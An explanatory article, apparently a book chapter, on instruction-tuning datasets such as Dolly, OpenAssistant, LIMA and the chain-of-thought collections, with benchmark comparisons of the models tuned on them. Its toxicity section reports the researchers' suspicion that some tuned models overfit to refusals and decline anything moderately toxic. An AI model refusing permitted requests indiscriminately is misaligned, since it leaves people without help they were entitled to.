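The records also contain the writers' own opinions. Denny Lee, another Databricks employee, told the podcast Changelog that he had written about what makes a great espresso and specified his preferred type of grinder, which coffee enthusiasts argue about fiercely. He readily called this bias. Lee knew of only a few other colleagues who had written about coffee. Because the 15,000 records cover so many subjects, two or three enthusiasts can supply most of the records on a topic.

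### OpenAssistant: one message at a time

More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations. Kilcher and colleagues worried that volunteers would leave in the middle of a conversation, so they divided the work into single steps. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label someone else's message, or rank replies to the same message.

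This saved every completed step, but it meant that different strangers could write the successive messages in a conversation. Someone who wrote a follow-up question had to imagine what the first person would want to know next. People wrote both sides of these conversations, but a conversation may not record any one person's attempt to get help.

#### Rules for each role

Volunteers in the assistant's role had to be polite and concise, use only information verified by credible sources, and ask for clarification when a request was unclear. If the user wanted an opinion, the volunteers had to present at least two common viewpoints without attributing any of them to the assistant. They could not include facts that a chatbot would have no access to, such as the current weather. On risky subjects such as medicine and law, they had to point out that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong.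 Their replies therefore imitate a good chatbot and don't simply show how people answer questions.

OpenAssistant volunteers who wrote as the user had to vary their requests and draw on real-life needs. The organisers asked them to avoid typing errors, attempts to get around the assistant's restrictions, and requests it could only refuse. These rules exclude many of the toxic requests that real users sent in WildChat, so a model tuned on OpenAssistant alone would have fewer examples of refusals to learn from.

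#### How a tree grows

Each opening prompt starts a conversation tree. Any message can have several replies, and each of these can lead to a separate continuation. Volunteers liked writing opening prompts so much that the software chose among them by lottery. A chosen prompt then passed through a series of states:

- **Initial review.** Several volunteers label the prompt. If they find spam or unsuitable content, the tree enters an "aborted" state and the software removes it.
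- **Growing.** The software hands out tasks to add replies, label them and rank the assistant's replies.
- **End.** The tree has reached its maximum size or met another stopping rule.

A human moderator could also halt a tree at any time.

The team changed the settings during collection. In the published version, three people reviewed each message, each user message could have two replies, and each reply could have one follow-up. The target size was nine messages, made up of one prompt, two replies, two follow-ups and four replies to those follow-ups.

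### From a tree to training data

The invented tree below has six messages. U marks the user's role and A the assistant's.

```
U1  Why does basil on a windowsill keep dying?
├── A1  Too little light and too much water      [ranked 1st]
│   └── U2  How dry should the soil get?
│       ├── A3  Dry to the depth of a fingertip  [ranked 1st]
│       └── A4  Water it every Sunday            [ranked 2nd]
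└── A2  Basil cannot grow indoors                [ranked 2nd]
```

Any path down from U1 is a valid conversation, which Kilcher and colleagues call a thread. This tree supplies the following training data.

| Use | Data |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on every full path | U1–A1–U2–A3, U1–A1–U2–A4 and U1–A2 |
| Instruction tuning on top-ranked replies only | U1–A1–U2–A3 |
| Comparisons between replies | A1 over A2 after U1, and A3 over A4 after U1–A1–U2 |

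Training on every path gives the model two different answers to the same question, which may teach it that a request can have several good replies. But it also makes the model more likely to give A2, which is false. Training only on top-ranked replies avoids this by discarding A2 and A4, a third of the tree's messages. The team trained one of its models this way.

The comparisons train a separate reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. For a conversation so far, $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a less preferred reply $y_l$, the loss is

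$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores A1 one point above A2, and 1.31 if it scores A2 one point above A1. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Volunteers often disagreed about the ranking, so the team combined their votes with a method called ranked pairs. Suppose two people rank three replies as A, B, C and a third person ranks them as B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, while two of the three prefer A to B. The method accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted, which gives the order A, B, C here. With only two replies, it is the same as a majority vote.

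Reinforcement learning improved OpenAssistant's models on some benchmarks but not others, whereas OpenAI had reported more consistent gains for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the OpenAssistant volunteers ranked text written by other volunteers, while OpenAI's labellers ranked a model's outputs. The OpenAssistant reward model was therefore not trained on the mistakes a chatbot makes.

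### What the volunteers produced

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Messages in the user's role | 91,829 |
| Messages in the assistant's role | 69,614 |
| All messages | 161,443 |
| Trees with only an opening prompt | 52,159 |
| Complete trees | 10,968 |
| All trees, including other unfinished ones | 66,497 |
| Languages | 35 |
| Quality ratings | 461,292 |

Almost four-fifths of the trees are a single prompt that nobody answered. Answers were scarcer than prompts because a good answer takes longer to write and often requires research. Kilcher and colleagues recommend the complete trees for most purposes, including instruction tuning. These contain 92,365 messages, or about eight per tree. The full dataset also includes 8,576 messages that the team counts as synthetic.

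#### Who the contributors were

The team posted a survey on the project's Discord server and received 270 responses, from about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of respondents identified as male and that the median age was 26. Education and familiarity with AI varied widely. Over 95% were glad to have contributed, though the team notes that active members were more likely to see and answer the survey.

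A few very active volunteers wrote a large share of the messages, so the data probably reflects their interests and values more than the survey can show. Conover saw a milder version of this pattern in Dolly.

Language coverage was uneven too. English and Spanish dominate, and together with Russian, French and Italian they account for over 83% of messages. The other 30 languages share the rest. The team attributes the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known people in the Spanish machine-learning community. Publicity seems to have affected the mix of languages more than the number of speakers did.

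#### Accuracy and moderation

The organisers told reviewers to research factual claims and to skip any reply they could not judge. When ranking, reviewers were supposed to place a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct one but above an incorrect one. These rules are sensible, but they depend on volunteers having the time and knowledge to apply them. In the survey, 59% agreed that the messages they rated were of really high quality, 30% were neutral and 11% disagreed.

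Kilcher and colleagues used an automatic toxicity classifier to check the moderation. Deleted messages scored markedly higher than retained ones, but even their average scores were low. The team suggests that moderators removed some of them for factual errors or poor grammar. The software also deleted acceptable messages if they replied to a deleted one. The test is evidence that moderation reduced toxic content, but it can't measure how many false statements remained.

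#### Pasted ChatGPT answers

OpenAssistant's guidelines prohibited unedited text from other sources and named ChatGPT as one of them. Volunteers still had a reason to cheat, because the website awarded points for replies, with extra points if others ranked them highly, and displayed a progress bar that encouraged longer messages. The organisers banned users they caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleted their contributions. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model".

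Such a search can flag human writing and miss generated text. A volunteer who followed the rule about medical questions might write almost the same phrase, while an ordinary recipe pasted from ChatGPT would not contain it. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some generated text probably got through, but don't estimate how much. A model tuned on this dataset may therefore have learned part of its style from ChatGPT, even though people wrote most of the messages.

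### Later human-written datasets

No Robots, which Hugging Face released in November 2023, went back to paid writers. Skilled annotators wrote 10,000 requests and answers in categories based on InstructGPT's, and 46% of the requests are for a piece of writing. Hiring writers gave the project more control over the mix of tasks than volunteers or a staff contest could. Unlike Dolly's licence, the No Robots licence forbids commercial use.

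The Aya Dataset, released by Cohere's non-profit research lab in February 2024, aimed instead to cover more languages. Almost 3,000 fluent speakers in 119 countries contributed about 204,000 pairs in 65 languages. Around two-thirds are original, and the rest are edited versions of existing pairs. Editing is quicker than writing new pairs, but the result may keep some of the original's content and phrasing. The project also used templates and machine translation to assemble a much larger collection of 513 million examples.

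It is hard to say how much people still wrote directly for open datasets in 2025 and 2026, partly because "human" can describe an original answer, an edited one or only the prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes data annotators as people who label datasets or rank model outputs, without mentioning writing answers. This is consistent with a shift from writing to judging, but does not measure one. Earlier, when it released Dolly, Databricks suggested giving its employees' prompts to a language model as examples, in the manner of Self-Instruct, to generate millions more.

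## What does the same base model learn from each dataset?

The studies described so far mostly tuned different base models and tested them in different ways, so their datasets are hard to compare. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues removed most of those differences by tuning LLaMA 13B separately on twelve datasets, using the same chat format and two passes through each dataset, and giving every version the same tests.

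The datasets still varied in size. The team sampled 100,000 examples each from Flan 2022 and from its chain-of-thought part, in which the answers begin with the reasoning. The others ranged from 15,000 examples (Dolly) to 210,000 (Baize), so a difference in results between two datasets may partly reflect their sizes.

They also tuned the model on two mixtures. The human mixture combines Flan 2022, the chain-of-thought data, Dolly and Open Assistant 1. The larger one adds GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Code-Alpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples written by text-davinci-003. The team named the models trained on the larger mixture Tülu, after a hybrid camel. (Later Tülu versions use other data.)

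| Training data | Average completion length | MMLU | GSM8K | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan 2022 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
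| Open Assistant 1 | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | 68 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | – | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture (Tülu) | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

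Lengths are presumably in tokens. The MMLU prompts had no solved examples, the TyDiQA prompts had one, and the GSM8K prompts had eight with worked solutions. The HumanEval column gives the estimated share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts works. The team used only 200 GSM8K questions, so differences of a few points on GSM8K mean little.

### Why no dataset wins everywhere

Flan 2022 produced the best MMLU score and the worst AlpacaEval score. MMLU answers are single letters, which suits a model trained on very short completions. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with that format, since putting five solved questions in the prompt gave the untuned model about half the same improvement, raising its score to 46.4. AlpacaEval requests are open-ended, and a few words are rarely enough to answer them.

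Fine-tuning on the chain-of-thought data raised the base model's GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0. Both models saw eight worked solutions in the prompt, so a lack of examples does not explain the base model's lower score. When the prompts asked for the answer alone, the tuned model scored 12.5 and the base model 7.0, so most of the gain depended on writing out the steps.

Super-NaturalInstructions had the opposite effect, cutting the GSM8K score to 4.0. This is close to the 2.5 that the same model scored when asked for only the answer, as one would expect if it skipped the reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version gives clearer evidence of this. On BBH, it scored 3.3 with prompts that demonstrated reasoning but 37.4 with prompts that asked for direct answers, better than its base model's 32.2, so it could evidently still solve many of the tasks. But the 13-billion-parameter version did badly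 with both kinds of prompt, so a habit of answering without reasoning may not be the only problem.

After training on ShareGPT, the model won 70.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, but its TyDiQA score fell from 43.2 to 30.5. Answer length is a more likely cause than a shortage of multilingual training data, which Wang and colleagues suggest made models forget some of their language skills. TyDiQA's word-overlap score, like ROUGE-L, penalises extra words, and replacing Alpaca's answers with GPT-4's longer ones lowered TyDiQA from 31.1 to 23.5 while raising AlpacaEval from 21.9 to 63.1. Open Assistant 1, with 35 languages, also lowered the TyDiQA score, while Dolly, which is in English, raised it. Dolly may have avoided the drop because it includes questions about a supplied passage, as TyDiQA does.

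Training on Self-Instruct made LLaMA worse on every test for which the base model has a score, although the same data had helped GPT-3. The team blames the dataset's poor answers, whose flaws LLaMA may have learned.

The larger mixture had the best average over BBH and the five tests in the table, scoring 45.2 against 42.0 for ShareGPT alone. It came first only on GSM8K and BBH, and did much worse than ShareGPT on AlpacaEval. Mixing datasets seems to give the model benefits from each one but weaken the style it learns from each.

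### P3, Alpaca and CodeAlpaca in all combinations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how particular datasets interact, which the two mixtures can't show. In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, they took 20,000 examples each from P3, Alpaca and CodeAlpaca and tuned LLaMA-2 on every combination. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The first column of scores averages six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. HumanEval here allows one attempt, and the chat score is GPT-4's rating of eight qualities such as factuality and completeness.

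| Training data | Benchmark average | HumanEval | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 15.4 | – |
| Alpaca | 61.0 | 15.1 | 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 60.7 | 17.9 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 61.1 | 0.3 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 59.5 | 17.1 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 61.0 | 8.3 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca and P3 | 61.9 | 18.2 | 58.2 |
| All three | 61.0 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

Training on P3 alone sharply reduced the model's ability to write working code. Adding Alpaca brought much of that ability back, so P3 probably suppressed it rather than erasing it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the HumanEval score fell from 13.7 to 4.6 with P3 alone and returned to 13.8 when Alpaca was added.

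P3 also lowered the chat score in every combination, whereas adding CodeAlpaca to Alpaca raised it slightly. The benchmark averages of the best and worst tuned models differed by less than three points. Larger combinations had more training examples, so some small gains may come from quantity. But when the researchers varied the amount of each kind of data used to train the smaller model, scores levelled off at about 10,000 examples.

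### Toxic and false answers

Wang and colleagues also ran two safety tests in the twelve-dataset comparison. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic replies. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

| LLaMA 13B trained on | Toxic replies (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
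|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 82.6 | 26.2 |
| Flan 2022 | 61.4 | 33.4 |
| Dolly | 78.9 | 32.9 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 5.2 | 48.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 89.3 | 22.4 |
| Code-Alpaca | 92.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2 | 56.7 |
| ShareGPT | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| Human mixture | 76.9 | 32.1 |
| Human and GPT mixture (Tülu) | 0.1 | 41.6 |

ChatGPT gave toxic replies to 27.7% of the same prompts and GPT-4 to 10.6%, so several student models were less toxic than the chatbots they imitated. The team suspects that the students overfitted to refusals and would refuse anything moderately toxic. A low ToxiGen score could therefore result from either good judgment or indiscriminate refusal.

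Training on Open Assistant 1 sharply reduced toxicity, even though its organisers had asked contributors not to write requests that could only be refused. The effect was fragile, since the 7-billion-parameter version still gave toxic replies 39.2% of the time, and the human mixture, which includes the same data, left the larger model almost as toxic as before tuning.

Caution also affects scores on TruthfulQA, where a noncommittal answer counts as truthful but not informative. The 30-billion-parameter ShareGPT model gave truthful answers more often than the 13-billion-parameter one (81.4% against 68.5%) but informative answers less often (71.0% against 91.2%), and its combined score was lower.

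### AlpacaEval rewards long answers

Among the 13-billion-parameter models, AlpacaEval win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a dummy judge that always picked the answer with more distinct tokens. Its win rates explained about 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewards length itself, because the datasets with the longest answers may also have had the best ones. A later experiment in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) held the model fixed and asked a version of GPT-4 to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

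Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's choices. The probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on request $x$ is

$$P = \sigma\left(a_m + c_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + d_m(x)\right)$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general advantage, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the typical spread of the length differences, and $d_m(x)$ accounts for the difficulty of the request. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, each additional word matters less. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

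The correction can go too far, because people sometimes want the longer answer. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), human judges preferred GPT-4's concise answers in 11% of comparisons, while the uncorrected win rate was 16% and the corrected one was 35%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the corrected rate is also unreliable for a model that always writes more than the baseline, because there are no answers of similar length to learn from.

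Wang and colleagues had 18 researchers and students judge answers to 332 requests. They preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tülu to the 7-billion-parameter one and to a model of its own size trained on the human mixture, but it still trailed ChatGPT. They also marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it addressed the request without serious errors or repetition. The large human-mixture model gave acceptable answers more often than the small Tülu, even though the small Tülu had scored higher on AlpacaEval, 48.6 to 43.4. A judge that compares pairs of answers can evidently prefer the better-presented model over the more reliable one.

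### The effect of a better base model

The same team also kept the data fixed and changed the base model. All four models below have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on the Tülu mixture.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | GSM8K before tuning | GSM8K after | Average of six tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 3.0 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 3.5 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
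| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 10.0 | 25.0 | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 12.0 | 37.0 | 45.7 |

The averages range from 22.2 to 45.7, a spread about as wide as the one across the twelve datasets. LLaMA and LLaMA-2 had similar GSM8K scores before tuning but were 12 points apart afterwards. Longer pretraining had apparently given LLaMA-2 an advantage that didn't show in its score before tuning, either hidden skill or a greater capacity to learn from the data.

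Larger base models gained less from tuning. The mixture raised the smallest LLaMA's MMLU score from 31.5 to 44.8, but the 65-billion-parameter model's only from 58.7 to 59.2. The larger model's BBH score fell from 58.1 to 54.4. Smaller gains would be expected if tuning mainly makes existing abilities easier to use, since the largest model could use them without tuning.

### Do models that imitate ChatGPT learn its knowledge?

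In early 2023, several groups reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. The results looked good at first, with crowdworkers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

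But the models did not improve on any of the team's benchmarks, and more imitation data did not help. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The rate for a second answer from ChatGPT was 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method with the same confident structure as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong.

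A second dataset had a different effect. It contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge found in Wikipedia.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like the test's | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Six thousand questions can hardly have covered many of the facts in the test, so the targeted data probably helped the models retrieve and state what they already knew. The drop in the middle row may likewise be partly due to the form of the answers, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with such benchmarks.

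They conclude that a modest amount of tuning adds little knowledge and that open models need better pretraining. They also warn against imitating a more knowledgeable model, because a student model that lacks the facts behind the answers may learn to guess. Later studies cited in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) support this warning, finding that models make up more facts when fine-tuning forces new knowledge into them.

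Wang and colleagues replied that imitation data can bring large improvements if it covers a wide range of skills. In their own results, ShareGPT raised the MMLU score by seven points, but their findings mostly agree with the imitation study's when the test formats match. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved questions in each MMLU prompt, and in that format ShareGPT raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score only from 46.4 to 47.7. It barely changed the HumanEval score with a single attempt (16.2 before and 16.1 after).

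The reply is more convincing for targeted data. Code-Alpaca, which is also imitation data, raised the single-attempt HumanEval score to 21.3. The largest gain, on GSM8K, came from human-written chain-of-thought data, so it is weak evidence about imitation. Both teams therefore have evidence that narrow data improves the skill it covers. They disagree mainly about whether enough such data could close the gap with ChatGPT, which neither tested.

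### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small dataset should be enough for tuning.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied, but the answers consistently had the style of a helpful assistant.

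Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. However, the researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote them had considerable contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

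Further experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not change the grade. Filtering the examples for quality raised it by half a point. But the filter also removed answers that were under 1,200 characters or written in the first person, so the gain may partly reflect length and tone.

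LIMA's original training data had no conversations longer than one turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After training with 30 multi-turn conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis that models learn most of their abilities in pretraining. The result only covers conversation, though, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether 1,000 examples were enough for mathematics or programming.

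### Later tests of the hypothesis

#### Style and reasoning

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, while the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given LIMA's instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. Preference ratings like those behind LIMA's main result can therefore miss a large difference in accuracy.

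They also varied the number of training problems. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Across several tasks, accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, for instance, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The formatting results matched the hypothesis, but accuracy did not level off after a few examples.

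The team also argues that tuned models can absorb new facts, and tested this with news from after the model's pretraining. This evidence is harder to interpret because the model tuned for reasoning already answered 32% of the direct questions correctly before either model had received the new facts, compared with 8% for the base model. Some of its advantage must have come from good guesses or older knowledge.

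#### LIMA's data against other datasets

LIMA's examples have also done poorly in comparisons with other data. In their study of the training loss, Chatterjee and colleagues trained five base models separately on LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2. With the standard loss, LIMA gave the lowest average score for every model. For Llama-3 8B, the averages were 45.5 with LIMA, 52.5 with Alpaca and 54.1 with Tülu 2.

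The other two datasets were far larger. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) corrected for size by taking 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. They trained 1,070 models from twelve base models. LIMA still gave no substantial gain over Alpaca or UltraChat, so its careful selection brought no clear benefit. Samples from FLAN's data lowered most scores, except on Natural Questions, which was part of the training data. The effects also varied with the base model, so no single ranking of the datasets applies to all base models.

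Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the base model predicts a text, was the best predictor of improvement. Datasets with lower perplexity helped more, and perplexity mattered more than whether a dataset's subjects resembled those of the tests. This fits the idea behind LIMA better than the results for LIMA's own data do, because text the model already predicts well can't contain much that is new to it.

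#### How much information does tuning need to add?

Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by retraining only its output layer. Such retraining was enough to make answers safe and less toxic, but it left a gap on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to single out the last layer. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to the model's weights $\theta$ and must reach a score of at least $\delta$ on task $T$:

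$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the team searched for short programs that work, and the lengths it reports are upper limits.

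A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas the untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With 151 kilobytes, it reached 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on that, so the last part of the improvement may require far more information. This reconciles the LIMA result with Raghavendra and colleagues' curves, because a little data can bring out most of a skill even if accuracy keeps rising slowly with more.

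The hypothesis is now well supported if it means that little information can make a pretrained ability usable. The evidence is against the broader reading of LIMA, that 1,000 well-chosen general examples are enough for any task. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still goes further and argues, from a model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples, that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a higher ceiling after extensive further training. Their best GSM8K score with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% starting from the pretrained version and 82.8% starting from the fully trained one. The further training included GSM8K's training problems, so some of the 24-point difference may come from direct practice.

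## What did written-out reasoning in the data change?

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA on each of twelve datasets. The chain-of-thought data raised its GSM8K score most, while Super-NaturalInstructions lowered it sharply. Both datasets consist largely of academic tasks with correct answers, but they differ in what the model learns to write before the answer, as this invented problem shows.

| | |
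|---|---|
| Prompt | A bakery packs 12 rolls in each bag. It fills 15 bags and sells 7 of them. How many rolls are left? |
| Bare answer | 96 |
| Chain-of-thought completion | Selling 7 of the 15 bags leaves 8 bags. Each bag holds 12 rolls, so 8 × 12 = 96. The answer is 96. |

When the training response contains only the answer, the loss covers just the number and the end marker. If a base model would start with a number 30% of the time and an explanation 70%, the first token adds at least 1.20 to the loss. Training reduces this loss by making explanations less likely, whether or not the model can do the arithmetic. After thousands of such examples, the model may answer immediately even when the prompt asks for steps.

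Writing out the steps helps because the model can use earlier results in later steps. Once it has written "8 bags", that result is in its context when it predicts the product. A model that answers at once must do both the subtraction and the multiplication before producing its first token, and it may get the problem wrong even if it can do each step separately.

*The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Flan-T5 and other small models often wrote no reasoning even when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". To test their reasoning, the team had to force them to write at least eight tokens before answering. This doesn't prove that tuning stopped Flan-T5 from writing out its reasoning, because its base model may never have done so. LLaMA's drop on GSM8K is better evidence, because the same model was tested before and after tuning.

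### Nine datasets among 1,836 tasks

Only nine of the datasets in Flan 2022 have written-out reasoning. They include GSM8K and e-SNLI, which adds explanations to the SNLI entailment pairs. Longpre and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter T5 without these nine datasets. The table shows the results, along with the effect of removing other ingredients. Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

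| Training data | Chain-of-thought suite | BBH with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022, complete | 35.8 / 34.1 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 28.8 / 24.6 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| Without input inversion | 32.2 / 23.5 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| Without balancing | 32.3 / 30.5 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| Without few-shot templates | 38.9 / 28.6 | 18.6 / 23.3 |
| Flan 2021 alone | 24.6 / 22.7 | 26.0 / 26.9 |
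| Super-NaturalInstructions alone | 13.8 / 14.3 | 8.0 / 12.5 |

Removing the nine datasets cut the zero-shot BBH score with reasoning from 33.9 to 18.2, and the score on a suite of five chain-of-thought tests from 35.8 to 28.8. The complete collection also did slightly better on held-in tasks and on MMLU, so including the nine datasets did not hurt performance on ordinary tasks.

The BBH drop is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the zero-shot score seems sensitive to almost any change in the recipe. Removing input inversion or balancing lowered it even more. Flan 2021 alone, which has no chain-of-thought data, scored 26.0, well above the larger collection without its nine reasoning datasets. This may be because the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks teach a model to answer without written reasoning, and the chain-of-thought data counteracts that.

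A second experiment isolates the effect better. With all sources weighted equally, removing the chain-of-thought data lowered the suite's score from 41.4 to 29.1, while removing any other single source left it at 38.6 or higher. However, Longpre and colleagues count only MMLU and BBH as held-out, so part of this drop may come from losing training on similar problems.

### Reasoning for a thousand tasks

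Kim and colleagues thought that nine datasets were too few for small models, so they had Codex, an OpenAI model, write reasoning for 1.84 million examples from 1,060 Flan 2022 tasks. They sorted the tasks into 26 groups and wrote six to eight demonstrations for each group. For each demonstration, two people wrote separate explanations and a third chose the better one.

The prompts gave Codex the correct answer before asking for the reasoning. Kim and colleagues found this crucial for quality, probably because Codex no longer had to solve the task. As a result, many of these explanations justify a known answer rather than show how Codex reached one. Codex still failed on some tasks, such as arithmetic, and the team filtered its output. They also left out sentiment analysis and coreference, where the explanations were too short to be useful.

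The table gives zero-shot BBH scores for models that answered directly and for the same models when they reasoned first.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| The same, trained on the CoT Collection | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| The same, trained on the CoT Collection | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 41.0 | 38.6 |
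| The same, trained on the CoT Collection | 42.6 | 42.2 |

Before training on written-out reasoning, both Flan-T5 models did worse when they wrote out reasoning before answering. After the training, doing so helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. Plain T5 also improved by more than eight points at answering directly, although every completion in its training data included reasoning. It therefore learned more than how to write out steps, but practice on the 1,060 training tasks could explain much of the gain.

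Variety helped more than volume here too. Flan-T5 did better on BBH after training on 10,000 examples spread over all 1,060 tasks than after training on 180,000 examples from the nine original datasets. The comparison favours the new data somewhat, because Flan-T5 had already trained on those nine datasets.

### Explanations from GPT models

Microsoft's Orca project, also from 2023, took prompts from the Flan collection and had OpenAI's GPT models write answers with explanations. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenOrca as a reproduction of this work. A record in such a dataset can pair a question from an academic benchmark with an answer written by a model. The distinction between task collections and synthetic data was fairly clear in 2022, but datasets like these belong to both categories.

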